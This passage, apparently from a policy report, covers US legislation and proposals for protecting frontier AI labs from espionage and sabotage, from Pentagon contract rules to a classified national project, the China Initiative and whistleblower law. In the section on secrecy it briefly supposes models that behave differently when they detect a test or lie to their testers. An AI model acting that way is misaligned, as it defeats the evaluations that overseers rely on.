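- It mentions insider threats only in connection with the Pentagon's own workforce. The framework must also cover theft, so officials could read staff vetting at the companies into it, but Congress didn't spell that out.
- It covers systems the Pentagon has acquired. A company's newest model, which it has trained but not yet sold to anyone, is probably its most valuable secret and falls outside.
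- It sets no deadline for the framework. The Pentagon owed Congress only a progress report, by mid-June 2026, and doesn't seem to have published the framework itself.

Rules that apply through contracts could also miss Anthropic, one of the companies that foreign services most want to penetrate. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, but left out Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

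The neighboring section 1512 is easy to confuse with this one. It requires a security policy for AI used within the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want to add the reporting duties that section 1513 lacks. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. By Vincent's account, a covered company would have to describe its security practices, disclose who has access to the weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that its answers were still accurate. It would have to report a serious incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and a material flaw in a model within seven days. The Pentagon would have 180 days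 after enactment to write the rules.

The bill was only a proposal in October 2026, but Banks may get part of it enacted through the annual defense bill. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes a measure he worked on in that bill to make government AI contractors report potential insider threats. In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a milder version. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on the same dangers.

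### The NSA playbook

The government has to work out what good security standards are before it can enforce them, and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would give that job to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. According to the House text in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), the center would write a playbook on defending the most dangerous AI systems from theft. The playbook would identify weaknesses at data centers and developers, the components that would most help an adversary if stolen, and ways to detect and stop thieves. The bill's definition of theft includes recruiting insiders and exploiting a model's public interface, so it probably covers distillation too.

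The NSA would also have to decide which levels of security, if any, need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. Under the bill, identifying those levels doesn't authorize regulation or enforcement. Congress would get a first report after 90 days and a final one after 270, with a version for the public.

The playbook would therefore be advice, but a regulator could later make the good advice binding. Arnold backed the bill as a first step, provided that the NSA worked with the FBI's counterintelligence division.

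House members introduced the bill in June 2025. FedScoop reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly later introduced a Senate companion. In January 2026, AGORA listed the House bill as not enacted. Its entry for the Senate bill, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), showed the same status in February.

### The bills for fiscal 2027

Congress usually passes its annual intelligence act as part of the defense act, as it did with the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by the government technology vendor Carahsoft, presents that year's intelligence provisions mainly as direction for the agencies on how to govern, buy and test their own technology.

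The fiscal 2027 bills have more to do with protecting companies. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version on July 20, which would expand the role of the NSA's AI center and strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), approved in May, includes sections on new functions for the same center and on a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. Another section would redefine which foreign bodies count under the economic espionage offense. These provisions are mostly instructions to agencies, so they would provide government help but not impose security duties on companies.

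On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the whole defense bill. The House published its own version the same day, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides still disagreed on some points. Negotiators often drop or rewrite what committees have approved, and the committee measures are not law until the president signs a final bill that includes them.

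Several other proposals would apply to AI companies whether or not they sell to the Pentagon:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft, would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Roll Call reports that they would have to explain how they secure unpublished weights, submit to outside verification twice a year, and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. It was still a discussion draft in September 2026.
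- The FRONTIER Act would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. One House member was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
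- The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in September 2026, would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. Mills describes the purpose as testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, so it does little about theft.
- The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, announced in July 2026 by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share threat information in good faith. It would let them compare notes on distillation.

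### One company crosses the threshold

Suppose a startup with 40 employees discovers in January how to train models at a tenth of the usual cost. It has no government contract and holds no classified information. This is how the bargain might develop if Congress adopted Feith's program and the Banks–Gillibrand bill:

- **January.** Officials notice the discovery and give the founders a named contact, an unclassified briefing and the offer of a security assessment. The startup owes nothing and can decline it all.
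- **June.** A fund that nobody has heard of offers to invest. The founders call their contact, who helps them find out whose money it is. They still owe nothing.
- **September.** The founders want to know which foreign service is interested in them, and the answer is classified. Someone at the company needs a clearance to hear it, and the company must protect what it learns. This is its first real obligation.
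- **The following March.** The company signs a $120 million Pentagon contract. It must follow the section 1513 requirements once the purchasing rules exist. It must also disclose who can reach its weights and certify its answers every 90 days. If it discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has stolen the weights, it must tell the Pentagon by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
- **Two years later.** The company is now one of the frontier developers and joins the compact. It gets help with vetting and a fast response to incidents, and must meet standards for access, monitoring, suppliers and breaches.

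Under the binding controls Heiding and Inglis propose, the company would still have its basic duties at that last stage even if it gave up the Pentagon contract.

The startup has no enforceable duty to protect its discovery for the first 14 months, when the whole secret might fit on two sheets of paper, so a spy who moved quickly could steal it and leave before any rule applied. Imposing a full set of controls in January could put a firm of 40 people out of business, so Feith is probably right to begin with help. But a duty to report a theft would be a small burden for such a firm, and Congress could impose it much earlier.

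### Would the standards become paperwork?

Critics of fixed standards expect them to produce paperwork without improving security. In their view, officials require the controls that made sense last year, companies hire people to document them, and inspectors check the documents. Spies read the same public rules and work around them. The 90-day certificates could easily become a formality, with companies resubmitting the last one under a new date.

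The paperwork may also drive away the firms the rules are meant to cover. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* reports that compliance costs often deter agile technology firms from working with the government. If duties apply only through contracts, a company can avoid them by declining the contract.

Congress anticipated some of this in section 1513, under which requirements must be proportional to the risk of theft or tampering and, where practicable, narrowly tailored to what each company does. The secretary of defense has to consult industry and weigh the security gained against any slowing of AI development. The same defense act harmonizes the cybersecurity rules in defense contracts to reduce the burden on suppliers, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. These clauses address the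 complaint about rigidity fairly well, but they also give a company's lawyers plenty of grounds to argue for weakening any particular requirement.

A better reply is to write standards around results. A rule that no single employee can copy the weights will stay useful longer than one that requires a particular brand of access card. An inspector can also test whether the weights are protected by asking an employee to try to copy them.

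Reporting duties also work better than lists of controls. It is easier to establish whether a company told the government about a theft within 72 hours, and a report gives counterintelligence officers a lead they might otherwise never get. Requiring a company to report who can access the weights could also be useful, since it may find that far more people have access than anyone thought. Yet a company can report only the thefts it detects, and competent spies try to avoid detection. Reporting duties therefore depend on monitoring standards, some of which will inevitably involve paperwork.

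## The case for running frontier AI as a classified program

Standards and reporting duties would leave the research inside commercial companies, and some people think no company can keep it safe. A company can fire an engineer for talking to the wrong person, but it can't jail anyone or station troops at a data center. On this view, the most advanced work should move to guarded sites under government control and staffed by people with security clearances, as work on the atomic bomb did in the 1940s.

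### The calls of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the argument in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He was a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had fired, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay on espionage, he conceded that China would gain little from the weights of GPT-4. He worried more about algorithmic secrets, because the labs were already inventing the methods for much stronger models. He guessed that these secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and wrote that thousands of people had access to them with almost no background checks.

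Aschenbrenner thought companies could probably stop ordinary economic espionage if they tried. He pointed out that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. But he expected China to eventually make AI its top target. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could then probably steal the weights even after a private crash program to improve security, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance of theft to below 10%. Researchers on such a project would work in rooms shielded from eavesdroppers, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He accepted that this would slow them down, but preferred doing research at 90% of full speed and keeping a lead to having no lead.

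In a companion essay, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture, rather than be nationalized outright. The venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea that November. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task (MeriTalk). The comparison is a little misleading, because the Commission wanted to win a race and proposed to do it largely through long-term contracts with AI and data center companies, which would have made the program more like a very large subsidy than a secret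 laboratory.

Congress hasn't created the program. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, asked for "moonshot" programs on the same model. That November, President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to science at the Energy Department's laboratories. He chose the voluntary measures described earlier for the AI companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true, and officials are more involved with the companies than they were in 2024. They examine some models before release and influence who gets them, and in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. But the companies are still private and still compete with one another.

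Some recent calls for public ownership have little to do with espionage. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving the technology with oligarchs.

### What Gladstone AI reported

The most detailed plan for a secure national project comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, hackers who had worked for governments, constitutional lawyers, data center executives, and researchers and executives at the leading labs. The project in question would build superintelligence, AI far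 more capable than people at everything. They reported these weaknesses, among others:

- **Espionage.** A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience said that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs. The report advises Americans to assume that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret the labs know.
- **Hacking.** A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. By this account, managers knew about them and left them unfixed for months.
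- **Sabotage.** The authors toured a data center with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The facility was worth about $2 billion.
- **Supply chains.** One Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers' temperature and power. These chips run even when the server is off, and an attacker who controlled them could tamper with the machine at a very deep level.

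The evidence for these claims is uneven. The security lead was describing a building he knew, but according to the report, a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the problem. That is a reason to buy the fix rather than to nationalize anything. The claim about penetration matters far more, and it rests mainly on the judgment of unnamed people. It may be right, but outsiders can't check it, and many passages in the public copy are redacted.

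Another former OpenAI researcher told the authors that the company's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because they expected at most a minor penalty for bad security. The researcher admitted that this was a guess. If it is correct, a law with serious penalties might achieve much of what the authors want from a national project.

### What Gladstone AI proposed

Harris and Harris want new data centers on empty land far from cities. Their sources doubted that anyone could adapt existing buildings, partly because spies can read a computer's activity from its electromagnetic emissions. One defense is to keep servers well away from the walls. Builders would start with prototypes as small as a single AI chip, let experts attack them, and fix the flaws before building anything large. Algorithm research would also move to secure sites, since a microphone outside a San Francisco office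 could pick up a secret worth billions.

Investigators would ask staff about their relatives and travel, monitor their communications and inspect their personal phones. The authors consider ordinary government clearances too slow and would rely partly on private background checks. They would expand a program that gives noncitizens at the national laboratories limited access to classified work, rather than exclude foreigners. One senior researcher estimates that foreigners make up well over half of the research staff at the leading labs.

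The government would help move manufacturing of transformers, cooling equipment and other critical parts to the United States, and pay for a secure replacement for ASPEED's chips. A former intelligence official told the authors that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to installation. The authors concede that this would take years and that perfect security is impossible.

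The oversight proposals borrow from the nuclear chain of command. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to approve the riskiest training runs. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have whistleblower protection, and nobody could use a dangerously persuasive model alone. The authors acknowledge that a secure project has to keep important information within a small group, which leaves fewer people able to object if that group abuses its power.

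The plan is less of a government takeover than its title suggests. The authors think the Energy Department would probably lead the project, but most of the energy and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run it day to day. The labs would still do the research, and private investors would keep a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. It could hardly afford the rest, because the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

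The most aggressive proposal is to combine the project with offensive counterintelligence from the start. American agencies would hunt for spies and also disrupt Chinese AI projects, because the authors don't believe defense alone would be enough. Several other recommendations, such as regular threat briefings and NSA testing of the labs' defenses, would fit just as well into Feith's compact with private companies.

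### Can the government classify private research?

The government mostly cannot classify a company's AI research unless the company agrees. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A training method a company invents with its own money meets none of these conditions. Officials can classify their own tests of a company's model, or work the company does under a classified contract. A president could rewrite the order, but would almost certainly need an act of Congress to stop private researchers from discussing their own discoveries.

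Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, no matter who thinks of it or pays for the work. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar material, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional when it applies to private citizens' own ideas.

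The Act could cover an AI model that had learned to design a warhead, but not a cheaper way to train models. Congress would have to create a new category for such methods, as it would for Arnold's plan to treat high-risk models as state secrets. That category would be hard to define because the same training methods can improve a weapons program, a search engine and a university project, whereas few civilians need to know how to build a bomb trigger. A definition broad enough to include discoveries that nobody had foreseen would also make secrets of ordinary software research and badly damage open science.

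The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers privately funded work. If a defense agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last a year, and officials can renew them. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply and face up to two years in prison if they don't. But the government normally learns about an invention from a patent application, so the Act misses the methods that foreign spies most want, which AI companies keep as trade secrets. A secrecy order also doesn't give the company vetted staff or a guarded building.

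The Defense Production Act could help a project obtain chips and equipment ahead of other customers, but it doesn't make knowledge secret. A president also can't simply seize the labs, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to take over the steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The government could therefore start a classified program now with companies that volunteered, but it would need new laws to compel the others.

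### What secrecy bought the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had most of the security measures that supporters of a classified AI program want, including background checks, censored mail, armed guards and a remote site at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Soviet Union still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British team in 1944, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate, came to Los Alamos at 18 and contacted the Soviets himself while on leave in New York. At least two other Soviet sources worked there.

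Neither Fuchs nor Hall was caught during the war. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables. The FBI questioned Hall but never charged him. Compartmentation might have limited the damage, but Los Alamos had relaxed it so that scientists could solve problems together. An AI project would also have to choose between strict compartmentation and open collaboration among its researchers.

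The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. They still needed uranium, reactors and factories, so they took four years to test a bomb after receiving the design. A country that stole a finished AI model could run it at once if it had enough chips. Leaks would therefore be more damaging than they were in 1945, which strengthens the case for tight security but also makes a classified program with imperfect security less useful.

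Secrecy probably worked better against Germany. In Aschenbrenner's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that graphite might work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. A German scientist then mismeasured graphite, had no published figure to correct the mistake, and the German program turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls the secrecy decisive. It surely helped, but Germany also lacked resources and decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale.

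But Fermi kept his result secret before the Manhattan Project existed. He was a university professor, and another scientist had persuaded him to withhold it. The best example of what secrecy achieved therefore came from voluntary restraint, which might be hard to repeat among thousands of employees at competing companies.

The secrecy was also more effective against Americans than against Soviet intelligence. Stalin knew about the bomb project while Truman, as vice president, did not. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project.

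The comparison with the Manhattan Project has other limits. Lawfare contrasts that project, which had a single intended use, with the public, civilian-led Apollo program, and argues that AI leadership will depend on many uses. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that secrets don't protect most military technologies the way they protected the bomb, and suggests that chips may be harder for a rival to reproduce than software. These points suggest that the government should guard a few things very closely and leave most AI work alone, but they don't show that model weights are safe in a commercial data center.

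### Would a national project invite sabotage?

The main objection to a national project is that it could make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical desert compound where the US government gathers the best researchers and chips to seek permanent dominance. China could see the compound by satellite, and its leaders would have reason to stop the project. If it succeeded, the United States might be able to dominate China, and if the Americans lost control of their AI, China could suffer along with everyone else.

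Rival states might start with spying and covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt training data. If that failed, they could openly hack the data center's power and cooling systems, then bomb the site. Burying it wouldn't help much, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. They think the threat of sabotage already restrains every country, and call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend inspections and understandings that neither side will fortify its largest data centers, though they still want strong protection against terrorists.

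Harris and Harris accept that a national project would risk escalation and that its electricity use would make it impossible to hide, but they argue that the current path is also dangerous. They expect that if a private lab came close to superintelligence, China would steal its weights, sabotage its computers and finish the work itself. A well-defended project could at least force attackers to leave evidence of who they were, which would make American retaliation more credible. They report that no national security professional they spoke to currently takes cooperation seriously.

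This is a good reply to the view that private ownership keeps the labs safe from attack, but it doesn't show that a government project would be equally safe. Chinese leaders might see a company's new model as a commercial product, at least for a while. They could hardly see a state project aimed at lasting supremacy that way, especially if its managers were already attacking Chinese laboratories.

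*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the proposed standoff would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. American counterintelligence officers would have to allow some of the spying and sabotage they normally try to prevent. The standoff also depends on frontier training needing many thousands of chips, because a much smaller project would be easier to hide.

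The government could also run a narrower program, with cleared staff and guarded sites but no campaign against Chinese laboratories. That would give Beijing less reason to attack, if Beijing believed there was no such campaign.

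## The case against tighter secrecy

Supporters of tighter secrecy usually measure its harm by how much it would slow research, and Aschenbrenner was willing to give up a tenth of research speed. Opponents think the harm would be greater and that much of it would fall on innocent people. Civil rights groups such as Asian Americans Advancing Justice fear it would harm scientists of Chinese descent. Many academics, and companies that publish their models, believe that American science leads because ideas and people move freely. Whistleblowers and their allies in Congress worry that rules meant to stop spies will also hide safety failures. Few critics deny that China spies on American companies.

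### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to catch people stealing trade secrets for the Chinese government. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026) describes how the initiative moved away from that purpose. Yang, who runs Asian Americans Advancing Justice, says that in 2020 the department's national security chief told all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft, with no apparent reason to think that every district had any. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics who had left some "nexus to China" off a form.

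MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the cases in 2021 and found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in only 19. By then, prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly because many others were in China or awaiting trial. Almost 90% of the defendants in the department's press releases were of Asian descent. Yang describes the vast majority of the remaining cases as paperwork, but this is an overstatement because the list also included hackers and people who had violated export controls.

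The best-known academic cases mostly went badly. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen of MIT of hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department, but dropped the case in January 2022 after learning that the department hadn't required him to disclose them. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese funding, but prosecutors didn't charge him with spying. The initiative did catch at least one spy, Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who had tried to steal aircraft engine secrets.

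The share of Asian defendants doesn't prove bias by itself, because China does recruit among people with relatives there. Stronger evidence of bias comes from the legal scholar Andrew Kim, whom Yang cites, who studied Economic Espionage Act prosecutions from before the initiative. Defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or plead guilty only to a false statement and get probation. This suggests that officials acted on weaker evidence against them.

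The false statement could be trivial. In 2014 federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of lying about when she had last met a former classmate from China. She had told them "I think 2011", but the right answer was 2012. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2022 the Commerce Department agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division under President Biden, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he believed that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He replaced it with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and had officials in Washington supervise cases against academics more closely.

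### Attempts to revive it

The House Republican Conference still calls the China Initiative "a vital tool", and Republicans have tried repeatedly to restore it. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative". A colleague of Yang's told AIP, a physics organization, that the bill would bring back the China Initiative "in all but name". The Senate didn't take it up. A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with instructions to revive the program's policies. Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, reports that lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026 after civil rights groups objected. Universities had objected too, according to Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails*.

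The remaining vehicle is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), a new version of the 2024 bill. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 14–9 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists its placement on the House calendar as the latest action. The bill would give the CCP Initiative its own resources for six years. The attorney general would report to Congress annually on ten subjects, including Chinese drones, but not on the number of investigations that agents close without charges, which Yang wants Congress to demand. That number would be the quickest way to tell whether the new program was repeating the old one's mistakes.

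It would also help settle whether the China Initiative has already returned without its name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Fisher had seen a large increase in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which hadn't led to charges. He may be right, but like any lawyer he sees mainly his own clients' cases.

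### The June 2026 hearing

Two days later Yang appeared before the House Select Committee on China alongside two witnesses who wanted tougher action. David Shedd is a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Michael Lucci founded State Armor, which helps state governments counter foreign threats. According to the transcript, House Select Committee on China's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), Yang accepted that the threat was real and made five recommendations:

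- Base policies on specific evidence of conduct, not ancestry, and train the people who enforce them.
- Don't treat administrative errors as crimes.
- Restrict ownership and lending where there are signs of foreign government control, not because an immigrant has family abroad.
- Provide anti-bias training, due process and public reporting.
- Pay for translation and education, so that immigrant communities get the information they need.

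Shedd wanted the Justice Department to prosecute more, but based on what people had done, and said "this isn't about profiling". Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether suspicion of one ethnic group meant looking in the wrong places. Shedd replied that the Communist Party does pressure people of Chinese descent, because it has the most access to them, but that it has also recruited Americans with no Chinese ancestry, including people at the CIA. He agreed with Tokuda that Beijing benefits when Americans seem to be profiling by race. Chinese state media use the subject. *重启“中国行动计划”？* (张, 2026), a commentary on the website of China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes American victims and critics of the China Initiative at length.

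Lucci's exchange with Representative Ro Khanna was much angrier. Lucci had written online that 1.5 million people born in Saipan, an American territory, and raised in China should lose their US citizenship. He told Khanna that this was "worth considering" for people with almost no other tie to the country, and later said he would consider it for other adversary nations too. Khanna called him a racist. Lucci said the charge was absurd, since his wife and children are Chinese, and denied that Chinese Americans are more disloyal than anyone else. Still, Yang's fear applies to the present as well as the past, because a witness invited to advise on espionage was willing to consider taking citizenship from a very large group without evidence about any individual in it.

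Chinese officials often coerce people in America by threatening their relatives in China, so Yang also proposed making it easier for researchers to become citizens and bring their families to America, where they would be harder to threaten.

### Judging people by conduct and access

Supporters of stronger counterintelligence reply that their proposals don't require anyone to consider ancestry. If an engineer born in Ohio can copy a company's model weights and one born in Shanghai designs its billing page, a sensible security team watches the first more closely. It also logs large downloads by anyone and reviews the recent activity of everyone who resigns. The Cipher Brief's *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence*, which argues for a much bigger effort against China, adds that the government should make its strategy public so people can check it for discrimination.

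This is mostly a good reply, and Yang's own recommendations amount to much the same thing, but whether it holds depends on what prompts officials to look. The Cipher Brief describes a researcher who resigned from a large American company, saying she had to help family in China. Her employer then discovered she had regular contact with Chinese government agents. The company's method was fair if it reviews every departure, but if her mention of China prompted the review, this was the method Yang objects to, even though it worked. The article doesn't specify which, and the case comes from a client of a private intelligence firm, so outsiders can't check it.

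Neutral rules can also have unequal effects. An employer that asks everyone about foreign relatives and travel will spend most of its time scrutinizing immigrants. Khanna told the hearing that 38% of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, so even a small rate of false suspicion could affect many people the companies badly need.

### Openness and the speed of research

The history of modern AI supports the case for openness. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model the following year. All eight researchers eventually left Google, and several founded companies. California made these moves easier because it has long refused to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. If Google had kept the design secret and its staff in place, AI would probably have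 developed more slowly in the United States, and also in China, where developers used the same paper.

American researchers also learn from work published abroad. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, American researchers were reproducing parts of it within weeks. Open models also let a university team study a model's insides without spending millions to train one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that closing American models would only disadvantage America and its allies. He said it wouldn't keep the models from China, since a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies couldn't stop a spy from taking it. But the ease of theft is also a reason to improve security, and a year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

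The best evidence that secrecy slows research comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also reduced later inventions that built on the hidden ones, held back commercial products, and led the affected companies to shift their patenting to other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960.

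More recent studies have examined the effects of suspicion. The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 100,000 American scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Another study, by researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT, found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, to 2,621 in 2021. That figure is weaker evidence, because the pandemic and better-paid jobs in China must explain some of the departures.

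In October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Pentagon announced that it had ended more than 80 collaborations after auditing the research security of major universities. Some of these collaborations may well have been helping China's military. But ending collaborations also prevents discoveries, which are harder for officials to count than the collaborations they end.

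None of these studies is about frontier AI companies, which became secretive without any government order. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design and training methods in 2023, citing competition as well as safety. A rule that made such a company lock up its weights would do almost no harm to science, because the company wasn't going to share them anyway. The openness argument is much stronger against rules that would restrict university research, published papers, open models or an engineer's freedom to change jobs. Algorithmic secrets are the hard case, because the knowledge spies want is also what engineers take with them when they move between American companies.

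### What secrecy can hide

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily tell when someone has broken the rule. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying that the plane had been testing secret equipment. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this argument without reading the report. The families obtained a copy in 2000 and found that it contained very little about the equipment but described poor maintenance at length.

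Compartmentation can unintentionally hide a danger. One team at an AI company might know that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, while another knows that the safety case relies on that test. If neither may read the other's work, nobody sees the problem. Outside researchers know even less, and Congress gets only some of the information. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* notes that its detailed budget recommendations are in a classified annex that has the status of public law, so the public can't read that part of the law.

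Companies can silence employees even when nothing is classified. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story.

Such silence can harm security as well as safety. Much of what outsiders know about weak defenses at OpenAI comes from former employees, including Aschenbrenner and the researcher who told Harris and Harris about two unfixed flaws. A counterintelligence program that made such people afraid to speak would lose some of its best sources.

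### Protecting the people who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may not qualify. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

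The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would cover contractors and former employees, allow reports to any member of Congress, and override nondisclosure agreements that forbid such reports. It would also explicitly protect people who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal the technology, which makes it a counterintelligence measure. Congress doesn't seem to have passed it.

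Supporters of secrecy reply that a company can guard its weights and still publish its safety findings. SB 53 already takes this approach with large developers, who must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They may redact it to protect trade secrets or national security, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The approach works for most findings, since learning that a model lied to its testers doesn't help anyone copy the model. It works less well if the finding is that a particular training method makes models lie, because explaining the danger reveals part of the method.

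A classified program would strain the arrangement much more. An employee who found a serious flaw couldn't publish it, and couldn't take the classified details to California's attorney general without authorization. The employee could still complain to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. But managers might respond by questioning the employee's security clearance, and since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have mostly declined to second-guess the government's clearance decisions.

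## What foreign intelligence services have taken or tried to take

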